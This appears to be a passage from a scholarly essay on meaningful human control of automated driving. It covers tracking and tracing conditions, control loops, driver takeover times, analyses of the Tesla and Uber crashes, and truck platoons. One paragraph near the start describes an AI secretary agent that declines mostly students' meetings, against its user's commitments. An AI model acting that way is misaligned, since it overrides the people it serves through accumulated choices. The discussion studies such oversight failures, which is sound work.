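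A more flexible approach is to attach exceptions to the rule. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, treat reasons as defaults, which hold until another fact defeats them. They are writing about AI agents that act on a person's behalf, but the idea transfers easily to driving. The ban on crossing the line would hold unless crossing it was necessary to avoid a collision and the other lane was clear. Designers would have to write such exceptions in advance, and Baum and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete set. They would have people inspect what the agent did and revise its instructions afterwards. Calvert and colleagues describe another option, in which a traffic management centre gives a car stuck behind double-parked vehicles permission to cross the line. That works for a stationary car, but the driver approaching the branch has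 1.2 seconds, which is too short to get permission.

Baum and colleagues also identify failures that testing one intention at a time would miss. In their example, an AI secretary declines each meeting for a good reason, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whom its user is committed to supervising. Navigation software could fail similarly by sending each car down the same quiet residential street. Every trip might be legal and sensible, but together they could make the street unpleasant to live on.

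### How a veto differs from an outer loop

The algorithm gives the outer levels priority, but it works more like a speed limiter than a cascade. A speed limiter passes on the driver's commands until the car reaches the limit, then overrides them. Similarly, John's intention to accelerate does not come from the duty to rescue, which overrides it. In a cascade, the outer loop supplies the inner loop's target, so the steering loop has no separate target that could conflict with lane keeping, and the outer loop does not cancel individual corrections.

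Information also travels upwards in the motorway example, where a driver who finds no safe gap changes the plan. The two rules have no such upward flow, so a car could brake for an obsolete line every day without anyone learning that the line should be removed.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the scale one feature of a cascade by suggesting that complex reasons affect behaviour only through more proximal ones. Their story of John does not fit this very well, because the duty to rescue affects his car's behaviour without John intending to stop. Someone at the manufacturer may have intended that cars should stop at accidents, but nobody had the proximal intention to brake on that road at that moment. The software supplied this step instead, and its commands are not human reasons.

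### Can a car recognise a reason?

One objection is that a car cannot apply either rule unless it can recognise reasons and notice when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accepted in 2019 that this might require an understanding of meaning that machines would not have soon. They replied that the condition applies to the whole system, including people and the design choices built into the technology. For example, a barrier between carriageways makes cars respond to the reason against crossing, although neither the barrier nor the car understands it.

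This reply works best when designers can anticipate what a reason will require. If they made every car stop whenever its sensors detected a crash, John's car would fulfil his duty without understanding it, but it would also stop where an ambulance crew was already at work. It would be responding to wreckage rather than the need for help, as the image classifier responded to snow rather than wolves. A person in the system could notice the difference, but in this case that person is John, who is trying to drive away.

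Vision-language models, which process images together with text, have since weakened the original objection because they can connect what is happening on a road with a rule or reason expressed in words. The difficulty now is establishing whether the reason influences the model's decision. *CARE-Drive* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model's driving decisions respond systematically and interpretably to explicit human reasons. Passing such a test would be good evidence of tracking for the reasons and situations it covered, but a car would still have to notice reasons that nobody had stated.

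### Does more distal mean higher in authority?

The algorithm ranks the authority of reasons by their position on the scale. This works only if the slower, more general reasons are also the ones that should take precedence. Traffic law provides a counterexample. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) requires road users to obey signs and signals even when these appear to contradict other traffic regulations, and gives traffic lights precedence over priority signs. An authorised official directing traffic takes precedence over all of these, so the official's raised arm, which is recent, specific and close to the car's behaviour, overrides rules that have stood for decades.

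The official's authority comes from the Convention, a very distal norm, but a car could not use the Convention's position on the scale to determine which instruction to follow. It would need the content of the norm, which in this case gives the nearer instruction priority.

Plans are also a problem because they can be more distal than laws. The motorway driver's goal of doing well at work may last for forty years and involve thousands of trips, whereas a temporary speed limit at roadworks may last for a morning. The career goal is more distal in both time and complexity, so the first rule would let it override the speed limit. Placing all laws beyond all personal goals on the scale would prevent this, but the order would then depend on authority and so could not explain it.

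The philosophical sources explain priority better than distance does. Bratman explains that Lucy's plan should constrain her momentary intentions because both are hers and she could not plan at all without some stability. This doesn't explain why anyone else's purposes should constrain John. For that we need an account of why laws bind people who would prefer to ignore them. Raz's idea that norms exclude certain reasons is a start, but we would have to examine what each norm excludes.

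Kozlovski objects more generally that assigning a proximity value to each reason suggests that all reasons share a common measure, when often they do not, and that reasons may fail to settle which option is best. This is too strong as a criticism of the scale, because reasons can be ordered without units, and one reason can be further from an action than another without being weightier. The objection does succeed against the algorithm, which uses distance in place of weight. If John were taking a seriously ill child to hospital, he would have a duty to the child as well as to the people in the wreck. Neither duty is clearly more distal, so the two rules would give his car no way to choose.

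## Where tracking and tracing sit in the loops

The driving loops and the outer end of the proximity scale fit into a single block diagram. The top block represents society and regulators, followed by blocks for the manufacturer, the route planner, the manoeuvre planner, the motion controller and the vehicle in traffic. The driver's block is beside the two planners and the motion controller. The outer blocks resemble the layers in the published version of Calvert's *Principles and Framework*. The inner blocks are Michon's three levels, except that software performs most of the tasks.

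During a trip, the inner blocks pass targets down and results back up, as Michon's levels did in the motorway example. The motion controller operates the steering, throttle and brakes. The driver can intervene at every level by entering a destination, requesting a lane change with the indicator, or turning the wheel. A much slower path leads from crashes and complaints to the manufacturer and regulators, who may respond with new software or new rules.

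The lower half of the diagram is a set of nested loops, but the outer arrows, in the upper half, form a looser network of influences. The route planner can give the manoeuvre planner a new target at any point in the trip, whereas the manufacturer normally sends no targets while the car is moving. Its engineers shape the planners beforehand, by deciding how a route and a view of the road will be turned into targets. Regulators can also bypass the manufacturer, for instance by licensing drivers, and social pressure can act on drivers directly.

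Neither tracking nor tracing is one of the boxes in this diagram, and neither is one of the signals.

### Cruise control in fog

Suppose a driver sets the cruise control to 100 km/h on a clear road and then enters fog, where they can see only 50 m ahead. The car stays at 100 km/h. If the driver takes one second to react and the car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 92 m to stop from this speed, but only 40 m from 60 km/h. The driver wants to be able to stop for anything that appears out of the fog, and so has reason to drive at about 60 km/h.

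The comparator subtracts the measured speed from the target and gets an error of zero. Tracking has failed even though set-point following has succeeded, and nothing in the car calculates the 40 km/h difference between the actual speed and the one the driver has reason to want. A better controller would only hold 100 km/h more precisely.

Yet the comparator works correctly. If the driver notices the fog and lowers the set speed to 60, the same cruise control becomes part of a system that does respond to the reason for slowing down. The path then runs from the fog through the driver's eyes and judgement to the set speed, and through the comparator to the throttle. Engineers could replace the driver's part of this path with a visibility sensor, or the road authority could put up variable speed limits that the car can read. All three arrangements could satisfy the tracking condition with the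 same comparator.

Tracking can also succeed when a controller follows its set point poorly. The simple cruise control described earlier settled at 96 km/h on a hill instead of 100, but few drivers would have reason to mind.

Tracking is therefore a property of the whole path from reasons to behaviour, including the people on it. Testing each component separately is not enough, because every component can meet its specification while a connection between them is missing. In the fog example, the missing connection is between visibility and the set speed.

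Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sometimes state the condition more strongly, suggesting that every element of the system should be maximally responsive to reasons. Taken literally, this would be bad engineering, because the outer loops rely on the motion controller to carry out commands quickly. Checking each steering command against traffic law would add delay, the cause of the weaving in the lane-keeping example. It makes more sense to require each part to do whatever allows the whole system to respond to reasons. The motion controller should then follow its targets closely, and the manoeuvre planner should choose targets that take account of the fog.

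### Why tracing is not a signal

Two drivers in identical Level 2 cars could make the same uneventful motorway trip without touching the controls. One knows that the car may fail to detect a stationary vehicle, is able to take over, and accepts responsibility for watching the road. The other believes that the car can drive itself and that only the manufacturer would be to blame for a crash. Every signal in the two cars could be the same, but only the first driver satisfies the tracing condition. The difference would affect the signals only if something went wrong and the first driver braked.

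Tracing depends on what a person knows, what they can do and what responsibility they accept. This person may be at any block, as the examples in the table show.

| Block | A reason that could enter here | A person who might satisfy the tracing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Society and regulators | Nobody should get hurt on the road | The official who approves the system |
| Manufacturer | Cars should slow down in poor visibility | The manager who releases the software |
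| Route planner | Avoid roads the car cannot handle | The person responsible for its maps |
| Manoeuvre planner | Leave enough room for cyclists | The engineer who chooses its safety margins |
| Motion controller | Avoid skidding on a wet road | The engineer who tests it |
| Vehicle in traffic | Keep the brakes in working order | The mechanic who services them |
| Driver | Get home safely tonight | The driver |

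These people need not be present during the trip. For an engineer who left the company years before a crash, the question would be what she understood and accepted when she chose the safety margins.

Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, call the route from a vehicle's behaviour back to people the "chain of control". Following the arrows backwards from a crash helps identify people who might meet the tracing condition. But being on the chain is not enough, because Calvert and Mecacci also require the relevant capacities and moral awareness. The second driver in the example, for instance, is on the chain but does not meet the condition.

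### Two taxonomies

Calvert and Mecacci divide each condition into smaller parts to find components that a control strategy could use. Their taxonomy of tracking begins with the people whose reasons can influence the system, from the driver to society as a whole, and the reasons themselves. The reasons follow the proximity scale, up to regulations and the moral values behind them. The reasons that should count may differ between countries. One legal system might give more freedom to drivers rushing to an emergency room than to drivers late for work, while another might treat them alike.

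Their taxonomy of tracing has two main branches:

- **Knowledge and capacity.** Knowledge comes from training and experience. It can be formal, as with driving lessons, or informal, as with reading the car's manual. Experience can be active or passive, and regular or irregular. Capacity depends on the type of task, from strategic planning to operations that a driver carries out subconsciously.
- **Moral awareness.** The person must be aware of generally accepted values and understand their own role. They must also accept moral and legal responsibility for the behaviour of the system they partly control.

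Michon's levels appear in both taxonomies, where they classify reasons for tracking and the tasks a driver may or may not be capable of for tracing. Tracking can be strong at one level while tracing is weak at another. For example, a Level 2 car might respond very well to its driver's strategic reasons by taking the driver where they want to go, even though the driver lacks the operational capacity to take over in an emergency.

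The taxonomy of tracing is narrower than the condition it is meant to break down. The condition allows the responsible person to be a designer, but the taxonomy is about driving experience and driving tasks, and Calvert and Mecacci describe the person who needs moral awareness as "generally the driver". An engineer's knowledge of how a sensor fails has no obvious place in it. The taxonomy is stricter in another respect. The original condition required someone to be in a position to understand that others might legitimately blame them. An official who understood this but refused to accept any responsibility could meet that requirement and still lack moral awareness as Calvert and Mecacci define it.

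They deliberately keep both taxonomies fairly general because, they argue, further branches would lead into unproven theories and abstract concepts that nobody understands well enough to apply. They also treat meaningful human control as a matter of degree. They call it a ratio at one point, but later argue that nobody can establish a theoretical maximum, since people's values and reasons nearly always conflict to some extent. Without a maximum, it is unclear what the ratio would compare.

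More modestly, they propose comparing cases. We might be able to judge that one driver is more aware of their role than another, or that a car responds to certain reasons better than it did a year ago. Such comparisons would be enough to guide many design decisions. Calvert and Mecacci go further and assign numbers to parts of both conditions in a simulation of a car overtaking a cyclist.

### Adding the vehicle and the road

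The proximity scale originally covered human reasons and the people who hold them. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, argue that this neglects the vehicle, the infrastructure and the surrounding traffic. Their Integrated System Proximity framework therefore extends the scale to vehicles and infrastructure. For each category, it has one row for reasons and one for "system control components", the people or things that act on those reasons. The table gives the main examples.

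| Category | Where the reasons are | System control components |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Values and laws at the distal end, plans and intentions at the proximal end | Society, policy-makers, designers, drivers |
| Vehicle | Operational design domain and vehicle legislation; closer to operation, what the software optimises and the limits on it | Automated driving software, driver assistance, communication with other vehicles and the roadside |
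| Infrastructure | Road design and guidelines on supporting automated driving; closer to operation, the goals and limits of digital traffic systems | Traffic management centres, traffic lights, road markings, signs |

In this framework, the reasons of vehicles and roads are those that people built into them, such as a road designer's wish to keep cyclists away from fast cars. Calvert and colleagues renamed the second row of the original scale, "human agents", because a traffic light is not an agent.

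In the framework, tracing arrows represent "humans tracing system ability", and tracking arrows represent the system's response to human reasons. Calvert later redrew the framework with solid lines for tracing and dashed lines for tracking. The arrows do not stand for signals, although a reader used to block diagrams could easily mistake the pair for a feedback loop in which people send commands and the system returns measurements. A car could satisfy one of the two conditions, tracking or tracing, without the other.

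The arrow for tracing also has two meanings. In the caption, it represents people's understanding of what the system can do. In the text, Calvert and colleagues describe people exerting control by shaping the reasons built into vehicles and roads, as when a policy-maker influences legislation. A policy-maker can do this without understanding automated driving. The arrow would then be present in the text's sense but absent in the caption's sense, which is the one the tracing condition requires.

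Calvert and colleagues concede that the proximity of some components is "open to discussion", but they say the exact position is not critical and mainly gives the framework structure. The automated driving software, for example, is hard to place. When they explain the framework, they stress that designers program nearly all of the software in advance, and they describe driver assistance as more proximal. But in another diagram in the same chapter, they list the software alongside the driver as a proximal agent.

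Both placements are reasonable, because the engineers supplied their reasons long before the trip but the software acts on them many times a second. So a component's position on the scale does not determine how fast its loop runs, and we cannot read the scale as a stack of nested loops. This does little harm if designers use the framework as a checklist of places where human reasons can enter.

In his 2025 framework for autonomous systems in general, Calvert acknowledges that tracking is "more difficult to capture" than tracing, because someone still has to define and validate the reasons for each system. Tracing is easier in that a diagram can identify the people who have influence, but it would take interviews or training records to find out whether those people have the necessary knowledge and accept responsibility.

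### The 2016 Tesla crash under both conditions

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking and tracing conditions to the fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla's sensors failed to recognise the lorry ahead. Tesla argued that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities, and that the driver had not monitored it properly despite several warnings to take the wheel.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that responding to the driver's pedals would be enough for an old car without automation, but not for a Level 2 car. The driver had not touched the controls for a long time, which they take as evidence that he intended to leave the driving to Autopilot. He also intended to arrive safely. These two intentions conflicted once Autopilot could not handle the road ahead, and the car could not detect the conflict.

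In the block diagram, tracking failed in two places. The first was the path from the road to the planners. If the data contained no lorry, the inner loops could follow their set points perfectly until the collision. The second was between the driver and the car. The car could not detect that he was in no position to intervene. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that when he failed to respond to its warnings, it could instead have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane.

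The second failure is stronger evidence that the car did not meet the tracking condition. The condition requires the car to respond reliably, but not perfectly, across a range of situations, so a single missed lorry could be a rare error. A car with no safe way of dealing with an inattentive driver has a defect that could matter on any trip. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control. A car that can stop itself when its driver does not respond is better at carrying out the driver's plan to get home safely.

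For tracing, they draw on earlier work that raised several doubts about the driver. He might not have been suitably trained to supervise a partly automated car, and he might not have known how limited his ability to do so was. The name "Autopilot", or a lack of experience with such cars, might have weakened his sense of responsibility for what the car did. These doubts suggest that he was not fully morally responsible, but they are only possibilities, since the car's behaviour cannot establish what he understood.

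If the driver did not satisfy the condition, someone at the manufacturer might have. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the gap between the programmers and the commanders can also arise here if a manufacturer uses its terms and conditions to shift responsibility to drivers who overestimate the car.

### Must the reasons be good ones?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the Tesla driver's reasons as intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that these are the wrong things to track, based on the distinction between motivating and normative reasons that also applied to Lucy in the fog. On a common philosophical view, a motivating reason is a combination of a belief and a desire, so people can have one without having the normative reason they think they have. They can be wrong about the facts, as Lucy was when she believed the lane was clear, or about what the facts give them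 reason to do.

The tracking condition comes from theories of individual responsibility, and Veluwenkamp uses this origin to argue that it concerns normative reasons. Those theories are meant in part to explain why people with an irresistible addiction are not in control of what they do. An addict acts on motivating reasons, because they want a high and believe that the drug will produce one. But they cannot act on the facts that count in favour of stopping, such as the better life they could have. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would be in control. Veluwenkamp concludes that these theories must be about normative reasons, and that the tracking condition must be too if it is to draw its plausibility from them.

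Some philosophers deny that normative reasons exist independently of people's motivations. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them appeal to the motivations people would have under ideal conditions. A car would then have to respond to those motivations, which may still differ from what its driver actually wants.

This need not mean that a car should refuse to carry out every bad decision, such as the gambler's trip to the casino. Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory the tracking condition adapts, require only that the process behind an action let the person recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and act on them in some. The driver and car together could still meet this standard if the driver can recognise a good reason and respond to it but ignores it this time. Meeting it would be much harder if the driver had stopped paying attention and the car could not reliably detect lorries.

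### From reasons to target values

If the relevant reasons were simply whatever the driver wanted, engineers could treat a reason as a target value. The driver in the fog wants to go at 100 km/h, the set speed records this, and the cruise control does the rest. Calvert and colleagues come close to this idea when they recommend that designers bring the reasons in the automated driving system towards human reasons plus a buffer, *b*:

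Reasons(system) → Reasons(human) + *b*.

The formula is a reminder to leave a margin for differences between the system's reasons and people's. It is not really arithmetic, because the buffer might be extra time for handing over control or a request for the driver's confirmation, and neither can be added to a reason. The formula also assumes that the human reasons are already available for the designers to copy.

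A normative reason may not be available in this way, because it can be a fact that nobody has noticed. In the fog, the reason to slow down is that a stationary car could be just out of sight. A driver who has not realised how little they can see will not convey this reason to the car through the set speed or the pedals. Either the driver or the car has to detect the poor visibility and work out how to respond.

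Suppose that the car should be able to stop within the 50 m that the driver can see. With a reaction time of one second and braking at *a* m/s², its speed *v*, in metres per second, must satisfy

*v* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ 50.

With braking at 6 m/s², the highest speed that satisfies this is 69 km/h, so 60 km/h leaves a small margin. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s², the maximum falls to 44 km/h. The reason to be able to stop is the same in both cases, but the target speed also depends on road conditions, so it has to change when either the reason or the conditions change.

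The car could set the wrong target speed either by measuring the visibility incorrectly or by measuring it correctly but using a poor rule for choosing the speed, such as one that ignores ice. These errors correspond to the two kinds of mistake that people make about their reasons. The comparator cannot detect either error, because both happen before it receives the target. Feedback control is still useful once the target is right, because it helps the car hold that speed accurately.

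### Can a reason identify the person responsible?

Veluwenkamp argues that the normative interpretation creates another problem. Supporters of meaningful human control also use the tracking condition to help decide who is responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, identify who holds particular reasons, partly to determine who is, or could be, in control. This use of the condition works only if reasons belong to particular people.

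If I should visit my mother because she is my mother, my reason is agent-relative, since it depends on my relationship to her. If I should visit her only because the visit would produce happiness, my reason is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce as much happiness has the same kind of reason. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On this view, a possible car in the fog gives the engineer and the regulator as much reason to want a lower speed as it gives the driver. If the automated car slows down for that reason, we can't tell from its response which of them was in control.

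Veluwenkamp considers three responses. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would make their account incompatible with several well-known moral theories. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone because they are states of a person's mind. This would also make it easier to treat a driver's set speed as a reason, but the account would lose the support of theories of individual responsibility and need a new justification. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option, which is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing for that purpose.

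The third option suits the block diagram best. Tracking would then concern only the path from the relevant facts to the car's behaviour, and tracing would concern only the people at the blocks. It would also prevent the weak argument that the driver must have been responsible for the 2016 crash because the car would have obeyed his brake pedal.

The drawback is that the proximity scale could no longer identify who was in control by showing whose reasons the car responded to, though designers could still use it to look for reasons. Tracing would also have to do more than establish that at least one suitable person exists, which is all its condition requires. Veluwenkamp distinguishes between whether an appropriate person is responsible and whether we know who that person is. A crash may leave investigators with several candidates, from the driver to the official who approved the car. To choose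 between them, investigators would need a standard for what engineers and regulators should have known, as well as one for drivers.

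## Whether drivers can play the part the loops give them

A fair standard for drivers has to start from what a driver can do in the time available. It helps to treat the driver like any other block in the diagram, one that responds after a delay, notices only some of what happens and has an incomplete idea of how the rest of the system works. Setting responsibility aside at first makes it easier to see whether a design demands something no driver could do.

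### How long a takeover takes

Delay is the easiest of these to measure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had drivers resume control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) reports that the drivers took between 2.8 and 23.8 seconds, and about 6 seconds on average. The upper end is uncertain, because *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) cites the same experiment for takeovers of more than 30 seconds. Drivers busy with another task responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

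Professional drivers are not much better at taking over. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested 22 truck drivers in a simulator. The drivers took 2 to 3 seconds on average to take over when they had been monitoring the system, and more than 5 seconds when they had not, for example because they were resting with their eyes closed. After taking the wheel, they needed at least another 10 seconds to engage fully with the driving.

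The table converts Eriksson and Stanton's times into distances at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The last column uses the earlier example of the gust of wind that turned a car half a degree off course, and assumes that nobody steers until the driver takes over.

| Driver | Time to take over | Distance travelled | Sideways drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2.8 s | 84 m | 0.7 m |
| Average | 6 s | 180 m | 1.6 m |
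| Slowest | 23.8 s | 714 m | 6.2 m |

The car in that example had 0.85 m to spare on each side, so only a driver nearly as quick as the fastest would have kept it in its lane. The steering loop needed 0.3 seconds to make the same correction.

A takeover time delays the start of the driver's corrections, but it does not make every correction late as the delay in the lane-keeping example does. Once drivers have taken over and understand the situation, they correct errors about as quickly as any other driver. Until then the loop is open, so either the software has to keep driving safely for as long as the takeover lasts, or the driver has to start taking over early enough.

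The time a driver has to respond depends on the loop. If the car's sensors detect a closed lane 200 m ahead, the driver has 6.7 seconds, which is enough for an average takeover but leaves almost no time to change lanes. If the car misses its exit, the driver has four and a half minutes to plan what to do at the next one. A driver who has been supervising can therefore step in easily at the strategic level, and at the tactical level with good warning. A driver who is not already steering will usually be too late to step in at the operational level.

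Drivers do respond faster in emergencies than those in Eriksson and Stanton's study, who were under no time pressure. But a quick response may not be a good one, because drivers can have both hands on the wheel long before they know how fast other vehicles are moving relative to their own. Calvert and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in which people needed up to 20 seconds to work this out.

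### The gap that crash reports reveal

Takeover times would matter less if supervising drivers were always ready, but Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* that they cannot be, and that partial automation leaves a gap in control. They examined three crashes: the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, one in March 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and one two months later in which a Tesla hit a parked police car in California. Official reports covered the first two, but for the third they had to rely on police statements in the media.

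The Uber crash best shows why the timing of an alert matters. The car detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before the collision and determined at 1.3 seconds that braking was necessary. But Uber had disabled emergency braking and relied on the person behind the wheel, even though the system had no way to alert them. That person was distracted and reacted less than a second before the impact. An alert at 1.3 seconds would probably have come too late, but one at 6 seconds would have given them about as much time as an average takeover takes.

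Calvert and colleagues first ask who had operational control, meaning who was physically directing the car. They find no gap here. The software was directing the car and could hand control to the driver at any moment, whether or not the driver was ready.

The gap appears when the tracing condition is applied. The drivers should have understood that others might blame them for a crash. But research on monitoring suggests that people with little to do lose track of what is happening around them and cannot prevent this by trying harder, so it is doubtful that the drivers could judge how well they would react. The designers knew what their systems could not do, because the manuals listed these limits. But many companies used disclaimers to shield themselves from blame, which suggests that the designers did not fully accept responsibility. As with the programmers and commanders in the original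 theory, no one had both kinds of understanding.

The argument about drivers is stronger than the argument about designers, because an engineer may feel responsible for a car despite the company's legal disclaimer. But the crash reports are not enough to establish the conclusion about drivers, since the driver's state was unknown in two of the three cases. That conclusion depends mostly on the earlier research about monitoring.

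Calvert and colleagues extend their conclusion to SAE Levels 1 to 3, which goes too far. A driver using adaptive cruise control at Level 1 still has to steer, and is much less likely to drift into passive monitoring than one whose car controls both steering and speed. Crashes alone also don't establish a loss of control, as Calvert and colleagues concede, and they add that an attentive human driver might not have prevented these three. The cases do establish that a manual can assign a task to a driver without giving them the ability to perform it.

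### The tasks that automation leaves behind

The next difficulty concerns what drivers are good at. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) used the engineer Jens Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour to classify driving tasks. Skill-based behaviour is practised and largely automatic, like holding a lane. Rule-based behaviour applies a learned rule, such as who gives way at a junction. In knowledge-based behaviour, the driver has to reason from what they know because no habit or rule fits.

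Heikoop and colleagues took the skills and road rules European authorities require of drivers and counted how many tasks of each kind remained or appeared at each SAE level. As automation increases, demand for skill- and rule-based behaviour falls rapidly but unevenly, while demand for knowledge-based behaviour rises. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that the framework identified a critical gap around Level 3, where a person is still the fallback.

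Automated driving divides the control loops awkwardly between the car and the driver. People perform skilled tasks quickly but reason slowly. Automation takes over the fast tasks and leaves the driver to work out what has gone wrong when the automation cannot handle a situation, which may be when time is shortest. A driver who supervises must also predict what the software will do, which ordinary driving does not require.

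A count of tasks gives a task that comes up once a year the same weight as one that comes up every minute, and it does not measure how hard each task is for a particular driver. Still, 11 Dutch driving examiners raised similar concerns in a focus group held by Heikoop. They complained that nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure that drivers understood the assistance systems in their cars. They urged designers not to make monitoring a key part of the driver's job. Some doubted that training would solve the problem, since monitoring well takes extensive practice and a temperament that not everyone has.

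### Scoring the people involved

If drivers and engineers each have only part of what the tracing condition requires, it would be useful to measure how much of it a system has. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe an "evaluation cascade" for this purpose. Assessors give every person who might be in control a score on a six-point scale, with 5 as the highest, for each of four aspects:

- A: whether someone exerts operational control;
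- B: how far a person is involved;
- C: how well that person understands the system and can use it;
- D: how well they understand their moral responsibility for it.

For each aspect, only the highest score among all the people counts. The assessors then work down the list. At each step they compare that highest score with the result of the previous step and keep the lower of the two. The final score is therefore

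min(*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*),

where each letter now stands for the highest score on that aspect. Taking the lowest prevents a system from making up for ignorance with, say, a lot of human involvement.

The published example is a car that either a person or the software can drive. The highest score for operational control was 5, so the cascade starts at 5. Involvement brought it down to 4, and understanding of the system brought it down to 2. The last step, moral responsibility, left the final result at 2, so the best score for moral responsibility was at least 2, but even a 5 would have given the same result. To improve the car's result, its makers would first have to ensure that somebody understood the system better.

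But the rule has a serious flaw, because it picks the best person separately for each aspect, whereas the tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose A and B are both 5, and an engineer and a driver have the following scores.

| | Understands the system (C) | Understands own responsibility (D) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver | 1 | 4 | 1 |
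| Highest score | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The cascade gives this system 4 out of 5, even though neither person comes close to meeting the condition. Calvert and colleagues call this situation a gap in control. To fix this, assessors should reverse the order, first taking the lower of C and D for each person and then taking the highest of those scores. In the table, this gives 1.

Reversing the order can lower a score but never raise it, so the published car would get 2 at most. The result also depends on the assessors' judgement, so two teams might well score the same engineer differently. The cascade is more useful as a list of questions about each person than as a measurement.

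### The driver of the second truck

Truck platoons are a hard case for any account of control, because several drivers share one system. In a platoon, trucks follow each other closely to reduce air resistance and save fuel. They exchange data by radio, so each can respond almost immediately when the truck in front changes speed. Calvert and colleagues (2018) consider a gap of 0.3 seconds between trucks, or 6.7 m at 80 km/h, at which the following driver sees little except the back of the truck in front.

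The automation has to keep such a small gap by itself, as a short calculation makes clear. Suppose two trucks travel at speed *v* and can both brake at *a*. The first stops within *v*²/(2*a*). If the second starts braking *t* seconds later, it needs an extra distance of *vt*. The gap between them is *vh*, where *h* is the gap in seconds. The second truck avoids a collision only if

*vt* ≤ *vh*, or *t* ≤ *h*.

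Speed and braking power cancel out, so the second truck has to respond within 0.3 seconds at any speed. No driver can do this reliably, even with a foot over the brake. Allowing 3 seconds for a takeover would require a gap of 67 m, which would defeat much of the purpose of driving in a platoon.

The table shows what a following driver can control while the platoon is running, if the automation handles both speed and steering. In the simplest systems the following driver still steers, but with the same poor view.

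| Level | Who or what usually decides | What the following driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The lead driver, who sets the route | Leave the platoon, if they notice that the route has changed |
| Tactical | The lead driver, within what the automation can do | Join, leave or take over for a complex lane change |
| Operational | The automation | Turn the wheel or brake, but too late for a sudden hazard |

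Calvert and colleagues illustrate the bottom row with an imaginary accident. Three trucks approach roadworks that close the right-hand lane of a motorway. The lead driver expects the truck to change lanes by itself, begins to doubt it and swerves left at the last moment. The swerve is too abrupt for the second truck's automation to copy, so the system signals its driver to take over immediately. At 20 m/s, the driver has 30 m, or 1.5 seconds, to respond. Zhang's truck drivers needed 2 to 3 seconds on average, or 40 to 60 m at this speed, even when they had been monitoring. The second truck hits the roadworks, and the third follows it.

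Somebody or something had operational control throughout. The takeover request formally passed that control to a driver who had done everything the job required but was unable to use it. Calvert and colleagues conclude that the tracing condition for meaningful human control was not met, and had not been met before the accident either, when the drivers' lack of capacity had no visible effect.

Their verdict on tracking is harder to accept. They hold that the platoon still broadly responded to the drivers' and designers' reasons, because the swerve fell outside its operational design domain. Yet in their study of real crashes, they counted a failure to brake as a failure of tracking, whatever the cause. The stricter view seems right, because everyone involved had a reason to keep the trucks out of the roadworks and the trucks did not respond to it. The limits of the design domain explain this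 failure but do not reduce it.

A second story, in the 2018 paper by Calvert and colleagues, concerns the strategic level. A platoon is taking cargo to the port of Rotterdam. The lead driver dislikes the signposted exit and decides to take the next one without telling anybody. Some of the following drivners notice in time, take the wheel and use the correct exit. The others are stranded with the leader in a provincial town. The head of the company fires everyone who arrived late because he believes each of them could have used the steering wheel.

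Calvert and colleagues disagree. Each truck responded to its driver's proximal reasons, since it turned when the driver turned the wheel, but by default it followed the leader's plan rather than the driver's plan to reach the port. They argue that even the drivers who took the right exit lacked meaningful control and were, in a way, lucky. If those drivers had looked away for a few seconds, their trucks would have gone the wrong way too. "Lucky" gives too little credit to drivers who were paying attention, but the point about design holds, because a system that carries out a person's plan only if they catch its mistakes is not tracking that plan very well.

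They propose letting the leader control a following truck only while the leader's reasons are compatible with those of the following driver. If their plans diverge, the truck should leave the platoon and take the exit by itself. More automation would then give the following driver more control. A destination is already data, so this is also one of the few cases in which a distal reason can be an ordinary signal. The software could compare the two routes 2 km before the exit, which gives 90 seconds' notice at 80 km/h. Even the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have time to check what was happening.

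This would not have worked if the leader had kept the new plan out of the navigation system as well as from his colleagues. Calvert and colleagues therefore recommend giving the system the relevant reasons as well as making it respond to them. The lead driver should also receive information about the state of the following drivers, and the following drivers should receive information about the platoon's status before a handover.

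No interface will give drivers enough time to respond to sudden hazards. The 2018 paper recommends that the driver of a following truck should not be responsible for its physical movement while it is in the platoon. Calvert and colleagues add in 2021 that platoons need a way to continue safely outside their design domain, because an emergency stop may itself be dangerous. They give the example of lane markings that disappear for a short stretch after roadworks, so that the system "flickers" in and out of its domain. Handing the truck to its driver each time would be worse than letting the automation continue as well as it can for a few seconds. Screens on the back of each truck could show the road ahead and seem to encourage drivers to monitor for longer, but Calvert and colleagues leave open whether they would improve emergency responses.

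### What Tesla users say about their cars

*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) examines how drivers experience automation on the road, which calculations and imaginary accidents cannot establish. It uses interviews with 103 people who had access to a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Researchers had recruited them through social media and interviewed them by video call for an earlier project. Of the interviews, 99 were good enough to analyse.

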